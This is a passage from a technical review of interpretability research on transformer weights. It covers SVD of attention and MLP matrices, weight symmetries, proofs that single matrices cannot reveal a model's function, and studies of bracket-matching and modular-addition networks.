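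A more basic limit is that SVD can't return more directions than the matrix's rank, which is a problem when features are in superposition. In the earlier example, a stream of two numbers held three features 120 degrees apart. If one neuron reads each feature, the weights are:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.5&0.87\\-0.5&-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

SVD finds only two read directions here, both with a strength of about 1.22. Because the strengths are equal, the directions could be any two at right angles, and at most one can match a feature. Millidge and Black accepted that their method can't recover features packed this way. They hoped it might still find a reasonable share of them, or a useful average where a model stores similar features close together. They also couldn't rule out that the model uses mixtures of several SVD directions instead of the directions themselves.

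Another reader pointed out that themes appear when you decompose a plain table of word counts, a technique called latent semantic analysis. For example, a recipe might contain "oven" and "flour" three times each, and a news story might contain "judge" and "court" twice each. The strongest direction in this table is an equal mix of "oven" and "flour", and the next is an equal mix of "judge" and "court". The decomposition groups these words because they occur together, which requires no understanding of cooking or law.

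Millidge and Black's random matrices only partly address this. They show that projecting an arbitrary direction onto the embedding table doesn't produce a theme, but not that a head with a "cooking" direction does anything more sophisticated than link words that often occur together. Another reader had noticed that the embedding table's leading directions are themselves interpretable, so a matrix that merely stretched those directions would also produce tidy lists. The removal experiment is better evidence than the lists because it measures an effect on the output.

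### Directions in use

Millidge and Black never got readable words from query-key matrices, and suspected that these deal more with syntax than with meaning. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, tried something different. Instead of reading the directions as words, they used them to break down the attention scores that a model computes on real text. If $r$ is the stream at the current position and $s$ the stream at the position being scored, the score is

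$$r^T W_Q^T W_K s = \sum_k \sigma_k \, (r \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot s)$$

A direction's contribution is its strength multiplied by how well each of the two positions matches it. A direction with a strength of 10 and matches of 0.1 and 0.2 contributes only 0.2, while one with a strength of 1 and matches of 3 and 4 contributes 12.

This approach assumes that a head's directions line up with the features it uses. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated why they would. They built a toy model that stored 20 features in ten numbers, and trained its one head to attend wherever one feature was present at the current position and another at the position being scored. The head's strongest pair of directions matched those two features. When they used 100 features in 50 numbers and gave the head 20 pairs of features to look for, its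 directions matched all 20 pairs. They also proved that training makes the match exact if features are spread evenly in all directions and the head needs only one pair. If the features are only roughly evenly spread, the match is approximate.

Part of the result depends on the features changing direction during training. SVD directions are at right angles to each other, so they can match several features only if those features are at right angles too. In the toy model, the features end up that way because it reduces interference between them. In a real model, many heads read from the same stream, and the features can't be arranged to suit every head. Franco and colleagues studied only one head and leave open whether the result holds with many.

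Rare features also matched the head's directions poorly. When each feature appeared in only 2% of inputs, only the most important pair lined up with those directions. Franco and colleagues explain that pairs of rare features occur too seldom for training to tune the head to them. This weakens the case for reading weights to find rarely triggered behaviour.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few directions account for most of the score, as they should if the directions match features and only a few features matter on a given input. They ran Pythia-160M, a small language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In the heads known to be involved, one to four directions were typically enough to account for how far the score exceeded the average of the other positions.

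That count makes the method look a little better than it is, because it is the smallest number of contributions that add up to at least the total, and contributions can be negative. If they were 5, 5, −4 and −4, one would be "enough" for the total of 2 even though all four are large. Franco and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't have this problem. They randomly rotated the directions while keeping the strengths the same, and the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few directions. So SVD picks out directions that matter on these sentences, at least in most of the heads they examined. Often the largest contributions came from some of the weakest directions, which someone looking only at the strongest ones would have missed.

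Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, search for the important directions instead of assuming they are the strongest ones. They give every direction in every head and MLP layer a scaling factor between 0 and 1, then train these factors to shrink as many directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions on a task close to the original, as measured by KL divergence. On the same kind of sentence about Mary and John, a small share of the directions was enough. Heads that earlier researchers had described as just copying names contained several directions with different functions. In another task, scaling single directions up or down shifted the model between "he" and "she". Ahmad and colleagues say that some directions remain hard to interpret. Their method also needs a task and data to train the scaling factors, so it shows what a direction contributes to that task,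 and the same direction may do something else in other tasks.

### Weak directions

Directions can also be compared with what chance would produce. A network's weights start out random, and random matrix theory predicts the strengths of a large random matrix. If the matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $m$ no larger than $n$, and its entries have an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$, nearly all the strengths fall between

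$$s(\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{m}) \quad \text{and} \quad s(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{m})$$

This range comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law. For 768 rows, 3,072 columns and a standard deviation of 0.02, it runs from about 0.55 to 1.66. Strengths outside it suggest that training has changed the matrix. A strength can fall below the range only if the matrix is not square, because the lower limit for a square matrix is zero.

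In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1 8B with this prediction. Query, key and value matrices had many strengths above the predicted range, while attention output matrices mostly stayed close to random. Several MLP matrices had strengths both above and below the range. In one BERT MLP matrix, the strongest and weakest directions overlapped by more than 0.5 with the main directions in which the layer's input varies. For a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, even the largest overlap would usually be below 0.15.

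Staats and colleagues then sorted each matrix's directions by strength, divided them into tenths, and removed one tenth at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of a given type. Removing the strongest tenth always raised perplexity a lot. In the MLP matrices, removing the weakest tenth raised perplexity more than removing tenths from the middle. This fits the arithmetic of the attention scores, where a weak direction can still contribute a lot if the input matches it well.

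The effect was larger in a BERT model that they fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the weakest tenth of the directions after fine-tuning cut accuracy sharply, but removing it before fine-tuning barely changed the final result. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* says that after fine-tuning, the weakest tenth can be the third most influential. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the weak directions and warn that compressing a model by deleting them could undo its safety training. The comparison doesn't establish this, because only a model that loses the directions before fine-tuning can learn to do without them. The researchers also didn't test safety training itself. But the result is a good reason not to assume that weak directions are expendable.

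A matrix that looks random can still matter to the network. Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier whose first two layers kept their random starting weights while the later layers learned. It reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for a fully trained version. When they removed directions making up 80% of the total strength in those first two layers, the partly random network's accuracy fell to chance, while the fully trained one still reached 50%. The later layers had learned to rely on details of the random ones. A comparison with random matrices can therefore show where training changed the weights, but the network may also depend heavily on weights that training did not change.

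### Faster methods and easy tests

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply SVD to MLP layers. They treat each SVD piece as a detector that responds to a pattern in the input, joined to an effector that writes to the output. They then measure each piece's direct contribution to the model's predictions. In the GPT-2 family, they found the most influential pieces orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a substitute network such as a transcoder.

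They also argue that SVD stays faithful to the original weights, whereas a substitute only approximates them. That is true, but many other splits are just as exact. For example, the matrix in the small example is also the sum of two matrices, each of which keeps one column and has zeros in the other. SVD stands out because its directions are at right angles and ordered by strength, but neither property guarantees that a piece works as a unit in the model. The case for SVD therefore depends on the measured contributions, which so far come from a family of models that dates from 2019.

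Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, cut each matrix into blocks of columns and decompose each block separately. They tested seven matrices in each of the 26 layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B, and all 182 passed. Such a clean sweep says more about the tests than about the method:

- The write directions had to capture more of the matrix's actual output than random directions did, but a margin of half a percentage point was enough. Ordinary SVD, which the paper presents as inferior, beats that margin in every layer for which it gives figures.
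- Adding a write direction to the stream had to change the word scores roughly as its vocabulary projection predicted. A correlation of 0.05 was enough, as was sharing two of the top 20 words. Only two of the seven kinds of matrix faced this test, and the first six layers were exempt because the match there was often weak.
- The software tried several block sizes and kept the best result that passed.

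In the MLP output matrix of layer 12, directions from blocks of the matrix captured about 12 percentage points more of the output than random directions did, while directions from the whole matrix captured 1.5 points more. In the last layer, block and whole-matrix directions did equally well. So the "strongest directions" can depend a good deal on how one divides the matrix, which casts some doubt on the idea that SVD reveals a network's natural parts.

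Two kinds of matrix failed in their original form. One was an MLP input matrix whose outputs Gemma multiplies by numbers called gates, which change with every input. Manvi and Tajreen measured the gates' average values on Wikipedia text and multiplied them into the weights, and the matrix then passed. For the other, the value matrix in attention, they fitted a new matrix to the mixture of values that the model produced on the same text. The directions they report for these matrices therefore reflect both the weights and that text, so different text could give different directions.

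## Can one weight matrix reveal what the whole model does?

Two networks can have very different weights and still give the same output for every input. This limits what anyone can learn from single weights, and even from some whole matrices, without looking at the rest of the model.

### Different weights, same behaviour

As with neuron A, we can multiply neuron B's input weights and constant by ten and divide its output weight by ten without changing the two-neuron network's behaviour.

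| | Input weights | Constant | Output weight | B for inputs 1, 1 | What B adds to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Rescaled | 10, 10 | −10 | −0.2 | 10 | −2 |

For the other three pairs of inputs, B is zero in both versions. Any positive factor $c$ would work, because ReLU, the step that replaces negative totals with zero, satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Each neuron can have its own factor. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes, called symmetries. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, is another symmetry.

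So we can't learn much about which of two neurons matters more by comparing the sizes of their input weights. Rescaling doesn't change the proportions between one neuron's input weights, and a vocabulary projection of those weights lists the same top words before and after.

Some networks allow this rescaling only in a different form. GPT-2 uses a smooth relative of ReLU for which the equation fails. In Llama's MLP layers, each neuron's value is a gate multiplied by a second number. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that in such layers one can scale up the weights that produce the second number and scale down the neuron's output weights.

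Attention heads have much more freedom. Here are two versions of a tiny head's query and key matrices:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad W_Q' = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_K' = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A zero in the query matrix has become a 1, and the 3 and 4 in the key matrix have both become 2. But attention scores depend only on the product $W_Q^T W_K$, which is the same for both pairs. In general, we can pick any invertible matrix $A$, replace $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and replace $W_K$ with $(A^{-1})^T W_K$. The two changes cancel:

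$$(AW_Q)^T (A^{-1})^T W_K = W_Q^T A^T (A^{-1})^T W_K = W_Q^T W_K$$

*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) works through the same calculation with the layer's constants included, and every attention score and output stays the same. The value and output matrices can be changed in a similar way, since replacing $W_O$ and $W_V$ with $W_O B^{-1}$ and $BW_V$ leaves their product the same. In a head that works with 64 numbers, $A$ and $B$ have 4,096 entries each. Many recent models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position in the text, which rules out most choices of $A$. Kim notes that one can still multiply the queries by any nonzero number and divide the keys by it.

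A query matrix on its own still shows which directions in the stream have no effect on the head's queries, because if $W_Q x$ is zero then so is $AW_Q x$. But its individual entries and its SVD depend on the choice of $A$. This is a reason to decompose the products, as Franco and Crovella did, and to be careful with results from separate query and key matrices, like some of those from Staats and colleagues.

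Which of these versions a model ends up with depends partly on its random starting weights, so the entries of a query matrix don't only reflect what the model needs to do. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) studied an idealised form of training that moves in infinitely small steps. Under this training, the quantity $W_Q W_Q^T - W_K W_K^T$ in a standard attention head never changes from its starting value. In a language model that they trained with ordinary steps, some quantities of this kind drifted during long training.

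#### A practical consequence

Kim tested how rescaling affects a common way of ranking attention heads, which uses the gradient, a measure of how quickly the loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying a head's queries by ten makes their gradient ten times smaller. Kim proved that rescaling each head separately can generally produce any ranking of the heads without changing any predictions. In 66 comparisons on language classifiers, typically only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three after rescaling.

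In the most extreme case, Kim started with two versions of a film-review classifier that made identical predictions and removed 22 heads from each according to its gradient ranking. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing.

Kim rescaled these models deliberately. In the eight public models Kim examined, the queries and keys were already nearly balanced, and balancing them fully required scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077. But even the mildest rescalings tested changed the rankings, and some model-compression tools routinely rescale weights.

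### Products that keep their meaning

Nguyen and Montúfar also proved something close to the converse. Suppose that a layer's attention matrices have full rank, meaning that none of the numbers a head works with is redundant, and that no two heads have the same query-key product. Then the only small changes to the weights that preserve what the attention layer does are the transformations by $A$ and $B$. The layer's function therefore determines the products $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_O W_V$. An earlier paper, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024), established necessary and sufficient conditions for two sets of attention weights to define the same function.

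These results treat an attention layer as a function of every possible input. Inside a model, a layer receives only what earlier layers produce, so other changes to its weights could also leave the model's output unchanged.

The products still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which one can rotate. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) explains that one can choose the coordinates inside each head independently of every other head, but a rotation of the stream has to be the same throughout the model. Neither choice affects Elhage and colleagues' word-by-word grids.

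Zhao and colleagues report that for MLPs with a single hidden ReLU layer, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, except in a special case. Deeper networks can have others. For example, if a neuron never activates, its input weights can take many different values without affecting the output. In experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite, networks were more likely to have such extra symmetries if they were narrower or deeper.

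### The objection to single matrices

Even a product with a fixed meaning describes only one part of the model. Wen and colleagues doubt that such a part reveals much about the whole. They use "myopic" for methods that examine individual parts, such as one weight matrix or one head's attention pattern. Among methods that inspect weights, they cite Dar and colleagues' vocabulary projections, a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues on visualising language networks, and Eldan and Li's 2023 work on tiny language models trained on simple stories. They object that some of this work looks at parts locally and neglects how they interact. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their own SVD method, which analyses each matrix independently, may miss behaviour that arises from several parts working together.

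The two-neuron network is a simple example of the problem. The three versions below have the same input matrix and constants but different output weights.

| Output | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − 2B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | exclusive or |
| A − B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | or |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | and |

Someone who saw only the input matrix could not tell which of the three rules the network computes. Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers that holds for any single weight matrix.

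### Small transformers inside a large random one

Their argument starts from pruning, which here means setting some of a network's weights to zero and leaving the others exactly as they are. If $W$ is a matrix in the original network and $W'$ is the pruned version, then every entry satisfies

$$W'_{ij} \in \{W_{ij},\, 0\}$$

They also need a definition of "nearly the same function". A network $f$ is an $\epsilon$-approximation of a network $g$ if, for every input $X$ under consideration,

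$$\lVert f(X) - g(X) \rVert \le \epsilon \lVert X \rVert$$

The input $X$ consists of one vector for each position in the text, and $\lVert X \rVert$ is the length of the longest vector.

Theorem 3 concerns a target transformer $\mathcal{T}$ with $L$ layers, which can have any weights as long as no weight matrix lengthens a vector. The theorem compares it with a much larger transformer, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{large}}$, which has $4L$ layers and weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. If the large network is wide enough, then with high probability one can turn it into a close approximation of the target just by deleting weights. In symbols,

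$$\Pr\left[\text{some pruning } \tilde{\mathcal{T}} \text{ of } \mathcal{T}_{\text{large}} \text{ is an } \epsilon\text{-approximation of } \mathcal{T}\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

for inputs with $N$ positions and $\lVert X \rVert \le 1$. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes, at the cost of a wider network. If the target's stream has $m$ numbers and its MLP layers have $w$ neurons, the large network needs

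$$m_{\text{large}} = O\!\left(m \log \frac{Lm}{\delta}\right), \qquad w_{\text{large}} = O\!\left(\max\{m,w\}\, L \log \frac{wmLN}{\epsilon\delta}\right)$$

where $O(\dots)$ means "up to a constant factor". There is a similar formula for the width of the attention heads. For a 24-layer target, the random network has 96 layers, and each of its MLPs has four weight matrices instead of two.

#### The lottery-ticket argument

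The proof builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. They suggested that a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can match the full network's performance when trained on its own. In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved a stronger version, in which the subnetwork approximates a target network without any training. Their proof required the random network's width to grow with the fifth power of the target's width. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020), Pensia, Rajput and colleagues showed that the random network only needs to be wider than the target by a logarithmic factor.

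Suppose the target has a weight of 0.37, and the random numbers are 0.62, −0.35, 0.11, −0.81 and 0.27. None is close to 0.37, but 0.11 + 0.27 = 0.38. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. The error therefore shrinks quickly, and the number of random weights needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

A single random matrix can't be used this way because pruning can only keep or delete the one number in each position. But with two random matrices in a row, each input connects to each output through many intermediate units. Each path contributes the product of two random weights, and pruning determines which paths remain. So a pruned pair of random matrices can approximate any one matrix of limited size.

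Wen and colleagues apply this idea throughout the transformer. They prune the large network's first two layers to imitate the target's first layer, the next two to imitate its second, and so on. This uses $2L$ of the $4L$ layers.

They then prune the remaining layers to do almost nothing. In each of these identity layers, they set the value matrix to zero so that attention adds nothing to the stream, and they prune the MLP so that it roughly copies its input. The MLP can do this even with ReLU because $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

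Small errors in each layer can grow as they pass through later layers, so the proof requires them to start very small. With a two-layer target and a normalisation constant of 1, some steps must be accurate to about $10^{-29}\epsilon$. This is feasible only because the width depends on the logarithm of the required accuracy.

*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for transformers without normalisation. Its method imitates the product of the query and key matrices, rather than each matrix separately, and does the same for the value and output matrices. The symmetries leave these same products unchanged. In tests on artificial data, the error fell exponentially as the random network grew wider.

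### Two transformers with a matrix in common

Corollary 3 follows because the identity layers can go at any depth. Suppose two transformers, $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$, do completely different things but both meet the theorem's conditions. For any matrix $W$ in the large random network, we can make the layer containing $W$ an identity layer, then prune the network once to imitate $\mathcal{T}_1$ and once to imitate $\mathcal{T}_2$, pruning that layer the same way both times. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the two pruned networks approximate $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$ and have exactly the same pruned version of $W$.

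A method that uses only this matrix has to give the same result for both networks. If that result is a specific claim about what the whole model does, it must be wrong for at least one of them. Wen and colleagues conclude that people should be cautious about using individual components to interpret what a transformer does overall.

### How far the result reaches

The proof supports a stronger conclusion than the corollary states. The two networks can share more than one matrix, because both can use the same pruned versions of all $2L$ identity layers. Two transformers that compute different functions can therefore be identical in half their layers.

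The weakness of this construction is that the shared layers do nothing. If the chosen matrix is a value matrix, it is all zeros, and a reader would correctly conclude that attention in that layer adds nothing to the stream. The reader learns nothing about the model's function but isn't misled, and can go on to look at other matrices. The corollary fixes the matrix first and then builds two networks around it, so it doesn't show that every matrix in a given pair of networks is uninformative. The "exclusive or", "or" and "and" networks are a better example because all three use the matrix they share to compute their outputs.

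The corollary also does not cover reading all the matrices together, and no such result could, because the complete set of weights determines the function. Even a large subset of the matrices may not determine it, however. Wen and colleagues point out that one can keep every query and key matrix in a transformer and set its final output table to zero. The model then outputs zero for every input, however meaningful its attention patterns look, so a model's behaviour cannot be inferred from its attention patterns alone.

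The networks in Theorem 3 also differ from the language models in use. Normalisation is hard to undo, so Wen and colleagues add a setting $b$ that mixes a normalised list with the original. Setting $b = 1$ gives ordinary normalisation, and $b = 0$ skips it. Their transformers also normalise the attention output before adding it to the stream, whereas the standard GPT design they compare with normalises after the addition.

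More importantly, these networks were made by deleting carefully chosen weights from random networks, not by training, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training produces anything similar. Wen and colleagues are right that bigger and more complex architectures can only add to the set of possible solutions, but training could still favour the readable ones. They acknowledge that their results concern which solutions exist and leave the effect of training to further research, though their paper also includes theorems and experiments on models that learn to match brackets.

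Theorem 3 shows that no method can guarantee a correct account of every possible transformer from one matrix. This falls short of the paper's claim of "definite proof" that myopic methods are not enough to understand a trained transformer. A method without that guarantee could still usually work on trained models, and Elhelo and Geva's ablation of capital-naming heads in Pythia 12B suggests that some do.

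Further evidence comes from networks that do useful work with random weights. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) pruned random transformers for machine translation and found that a one-layer version did about as well as a six-layer one. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) left the inner weights at their random starting values, without pruning, and trained only the embedding and unembedding tables. These models consistently reached perfect accuracy on all four algorithmic tasks in the study.

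Reading every attention and MLP matrix in those models would not reveal which task the model performs, because the matrices were set at random before anyone chose a task. The models do use these matrices, unlike the identity layers in the proof. Multiplying them by the trained embedding tables might reveal the task, so the example is stronger evidence against reading the inner matrices in isolation than against the grids of Elhage and colleagues. Fully trained models differ because training adjusts their inner matrices too.

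### Groups of parts

Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict research on circuits, which are groups of parts that together carry out a task. They cite Elhage and colleagues' work as an example and say a particular model can still be understood at this level. Unlike an explanation based on a single weight matrix, a circuit explanation such as the account of induction heads covers how the parts interact.

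Even looking at more parts of a model doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for some small networks trained on toy tasks. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a similar problem in pre-trained language models from three families. The researchers tested every subset of each group of neurons that seemed to account for an answer. More than one subset was often sufficient when the model's confidence in its answer was low, but less often when it was high.

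## Do networks that learn the same task use the same internal parts?

Wen and colleagues proved Theorem 3 and also trained small transformers to match brackets, a task simple enough that they could derive which weights would solve it.

### Matching brackets

A Dyck language consists of strings of brackets that open and close in the right order. For example, "[()]" is in the language and "([)]" isn't. A bounded Dyck language limits the depth, which is the number of brackets still open at any point. Wen and colleagues mostly used two types of bracket and a maximum depth of 4.

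A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to a list and removing it when its matching closing bracket appears. The last bracket on the list must close next. After "[()", only "[" is left, so the next closing bracket must be "]". The obvious transformer version is an attention head that always attends to the last bracket still open. Earlier researchers had seen patterns like this in trained models, and others had shown how to build a transformer that works this way.

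Wen and colleagues worked out which other attention patterns would do. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Write $e(t)$ for the first layer's output for bracket $t$. Let $o$ be an opening bracket and $c$ its partner, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be any two closing brackets that leave something open. Theorem 1 gives this *balance condition* on the second layer:

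$$(e(q_1) - e(q_2))^T \, W_Q^T W_K \, (e(o) - e(c)) = 0$$

A closing bracket's attention score for $o$ may be higher or lower than its score for $c$, but the gap must be the same for every closing bracket. The condition does not require the head to attend to the last open bracket.

#### Why matched pairs have to cancel

The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a standard argument about formal languages that repeats part of a string any number of times. The strings "[()" and "(()" need different closing brackets next. If we insert a thousand copies of "[]" after the first bracket of each, the right answers stay the same. But suppose each extra pair adds some vector $u$ to the total that the second-layer head collects. If $u$ is not zero, then with enough pairs the total points almost exactly along $u$. Normalisation then removes the total's length, leaving almost no trace of the first bracket.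 So $u$ must be zero in a model that is right at every length.

For a closing bracket $q$, write $s(q,o)$ and $s(q,c)$ for its attention scores, and $v_o$ and $v_c$ for what the value matrix takes from the pair. Then

$$e^{s(q,o)} v_o + e^{s(q,c)} v_c = 0$$

The two vectors must point in opposite directions, with lengths that exactly offset the difference in attention. Since $v_o$ and $v_c$ don't depend on $q$, the gap between the scores can't either. This is the balance condition. The theorem assumes that no bracket's contribution is zero. Conversely, if the first layer's outputs are linearly independent, any query and key matrices that meet the condition can be part of a perfect solution, given a suitable value matrix and a large enough MLP.

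Uniform attention, in which a head attends equally to every position so far, meets the condition because all the gaps are zero. After "[()", such a head adds up all three brackets. The "(" and ")" cancel, which leaves "[" for the MLP. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate the language at any length. When they kept the attention uniform and trained the rest, accuracy exceeded 99%.

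Someone who read only the query and key matrices of such a model would learn nothing about brackets. But in the proof's construction, the value matrix sends each opening bracket and its matching closing bracket in opposite directions, so a reader who combined that matrix with the first layer's outputs could see that the two cancel. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against relying on attention patterns, but it doesn't show that the weights as a whole can't be read.

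#### What training produced

To see which solutions training favours, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on strings shorter than 28 brackets. Every model predicted a final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy. Most of the models' attention patterns didn't look like a stack, and they varied with the random starting weights.

Wen and colleagues measured the difference between two attention patterns by summing the squared differences between their entries. On the string "]](((())))", this difference averaged 2.20 over 40 random starts for models that received position information and 2.27 for models that didn't. Purely random patterns differed by 2.85. These are real differences in what the heads do, because the symmetries of the query and key matrices leave attention patterns unchanged.

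A score close to that of random patterns means that separately trained heads disagree, not that their attention is random. Random patterns spread attention over many positions, so two of them are never very far apart, whereas two heads that each concentrate on a different position can differ by much more. In three-layer models, patterns in the third layer differed by about 24 to 26, compared with 3.33 for random patterns, while patterns in the first layer hardly varied.

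When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to give each combination of type and depth a different number, the variation fell to 0.24. This is a version of the set-up in Theorem 1, which has a great many possible solutions, yet training found nearly the same one each time. The patterns changed with the learning rate and with other choices of first layer, and most still didn't resemble a stack. Evidently, how much separately trained models differ depends a lot on what the designer fixes before training.

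The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so most had not learned a fully general method. Wen and colleagues then penalised models during training if adding a block of matched brackets to the front of a string changed their predictions. This brought the models closer to the balance condition and improved their accuracy on long strings. Among models trained without the penalty, those that violated the condition more were less accurate. That correlation disappeared when the researchers used strings that could end with brackets still open, although the penalty still helped. The balance condition was therefore useful in practice, even though no one could have guessed it from a single attention pattern.

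A clear attention pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy its input, and its attention head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. This pattern can't explain how the model copied opening brackets. The residual stream already carries each bracket to the output, so the model can copy without using attention.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) suggests that attention patterns can help predict a model's behaviour without causing it. The study compared many models trained to classify strings with one type of bracket. Certain attention patterns predicted which models would apply the nested rule to unfamiliar strings, even though intervening on those patterns suggested that they suppressed that behaviour.

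### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as when a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer did this by turning numbers into angles and adding them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers from 0 to 58 and found what they took to be two different methods in networks with very similar embeddings.

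In both kinds of network, the embedding table places the numbers around circles. On a given circle, a number $t$ sits at the angle $\omega t$, where $\omega$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/59$. The "Clock" method adds the angles of $a$ and $b$, using identities such as

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

It therefore has to multiply numbers that come from the two inputs, which attention can do. The "Pizza" method needs only the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

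$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right) \times \left(\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 2 is in the direction of 1, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 3. The midpoint of 5 and 9 is in the opposite direction, toward 7. Each pair adds up to 2 on a 12-hour clock, and all three midpoints are on the line through 1 and 7. A network can therefore find the sum of two numbers by working out which line their midpoint is on. This takes only something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

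The weakness of the Pizza method is pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The two methods consequently give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\omega(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(\omega(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks can make up for this by using several circles with different spacings, because a pair that is opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one network's embeddings to a single circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

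Both networks have circles in their embedding tables, so the table alone doesn't show whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza method. To tell them apart, Zhong and colleagues compared one network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was constant. They measured how the scores respond to small changes in each input's embedding. A method based on the midpoint should respond the same way to both inputs. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the other. In the constant-attention network, the score for the right answer also depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%.

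#### Are they really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disagree that these are two methods. They downloaded the same trained networks and, instead of examining neurons one by one, grouped all the neurons that used the same circle. Before ReLU, a neuron in such a group has a value close to

$$\cos(\omega a + \phi_L) + \cos(\omega b + \phi_R)$$

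where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are constants that differ between neurons. If $\phi_L$ equals $\phi_R$ in every neuron, the whole group depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the midpoint. This is what Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in both networks. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each group they examined. The supposed Clock network also had the strongest activations when the inputs were close together, which was meant to be the mark of a Pizza.

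They prove that the Clock's multiplied terms can't occur in neurons of this form, and conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally. The proof assumes the form of the neurons, so the conclusion depends on how well real neurons fit it, and they report a very good fit. Their results don't explain why the two networks' final scores depend on the distance between the inputs to very different degrees. The networks may share a first step but use its output differently.

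*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description of both networks, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders on division by 3 and by 5. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals. One group in the Pizza network has a spacing of about 3.9, so if it responds strongly to a number, it also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below. Several groups with different spacings together pick out one answer. The paper acknowledges that the two networks differ at a lower level, so whether they "use the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed the description is.

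The difference matters in networks trained to sort lists. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports on two-layer transformers that saw the same data in the same order, differed only in their starting weights, and all sorted perfectly. Removing the second attention layer split them into two clear groups, because some depended on that layer and others didn't. Only the ones that depended on it could sort lists longer than any they had trained on.

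### Composing permutations

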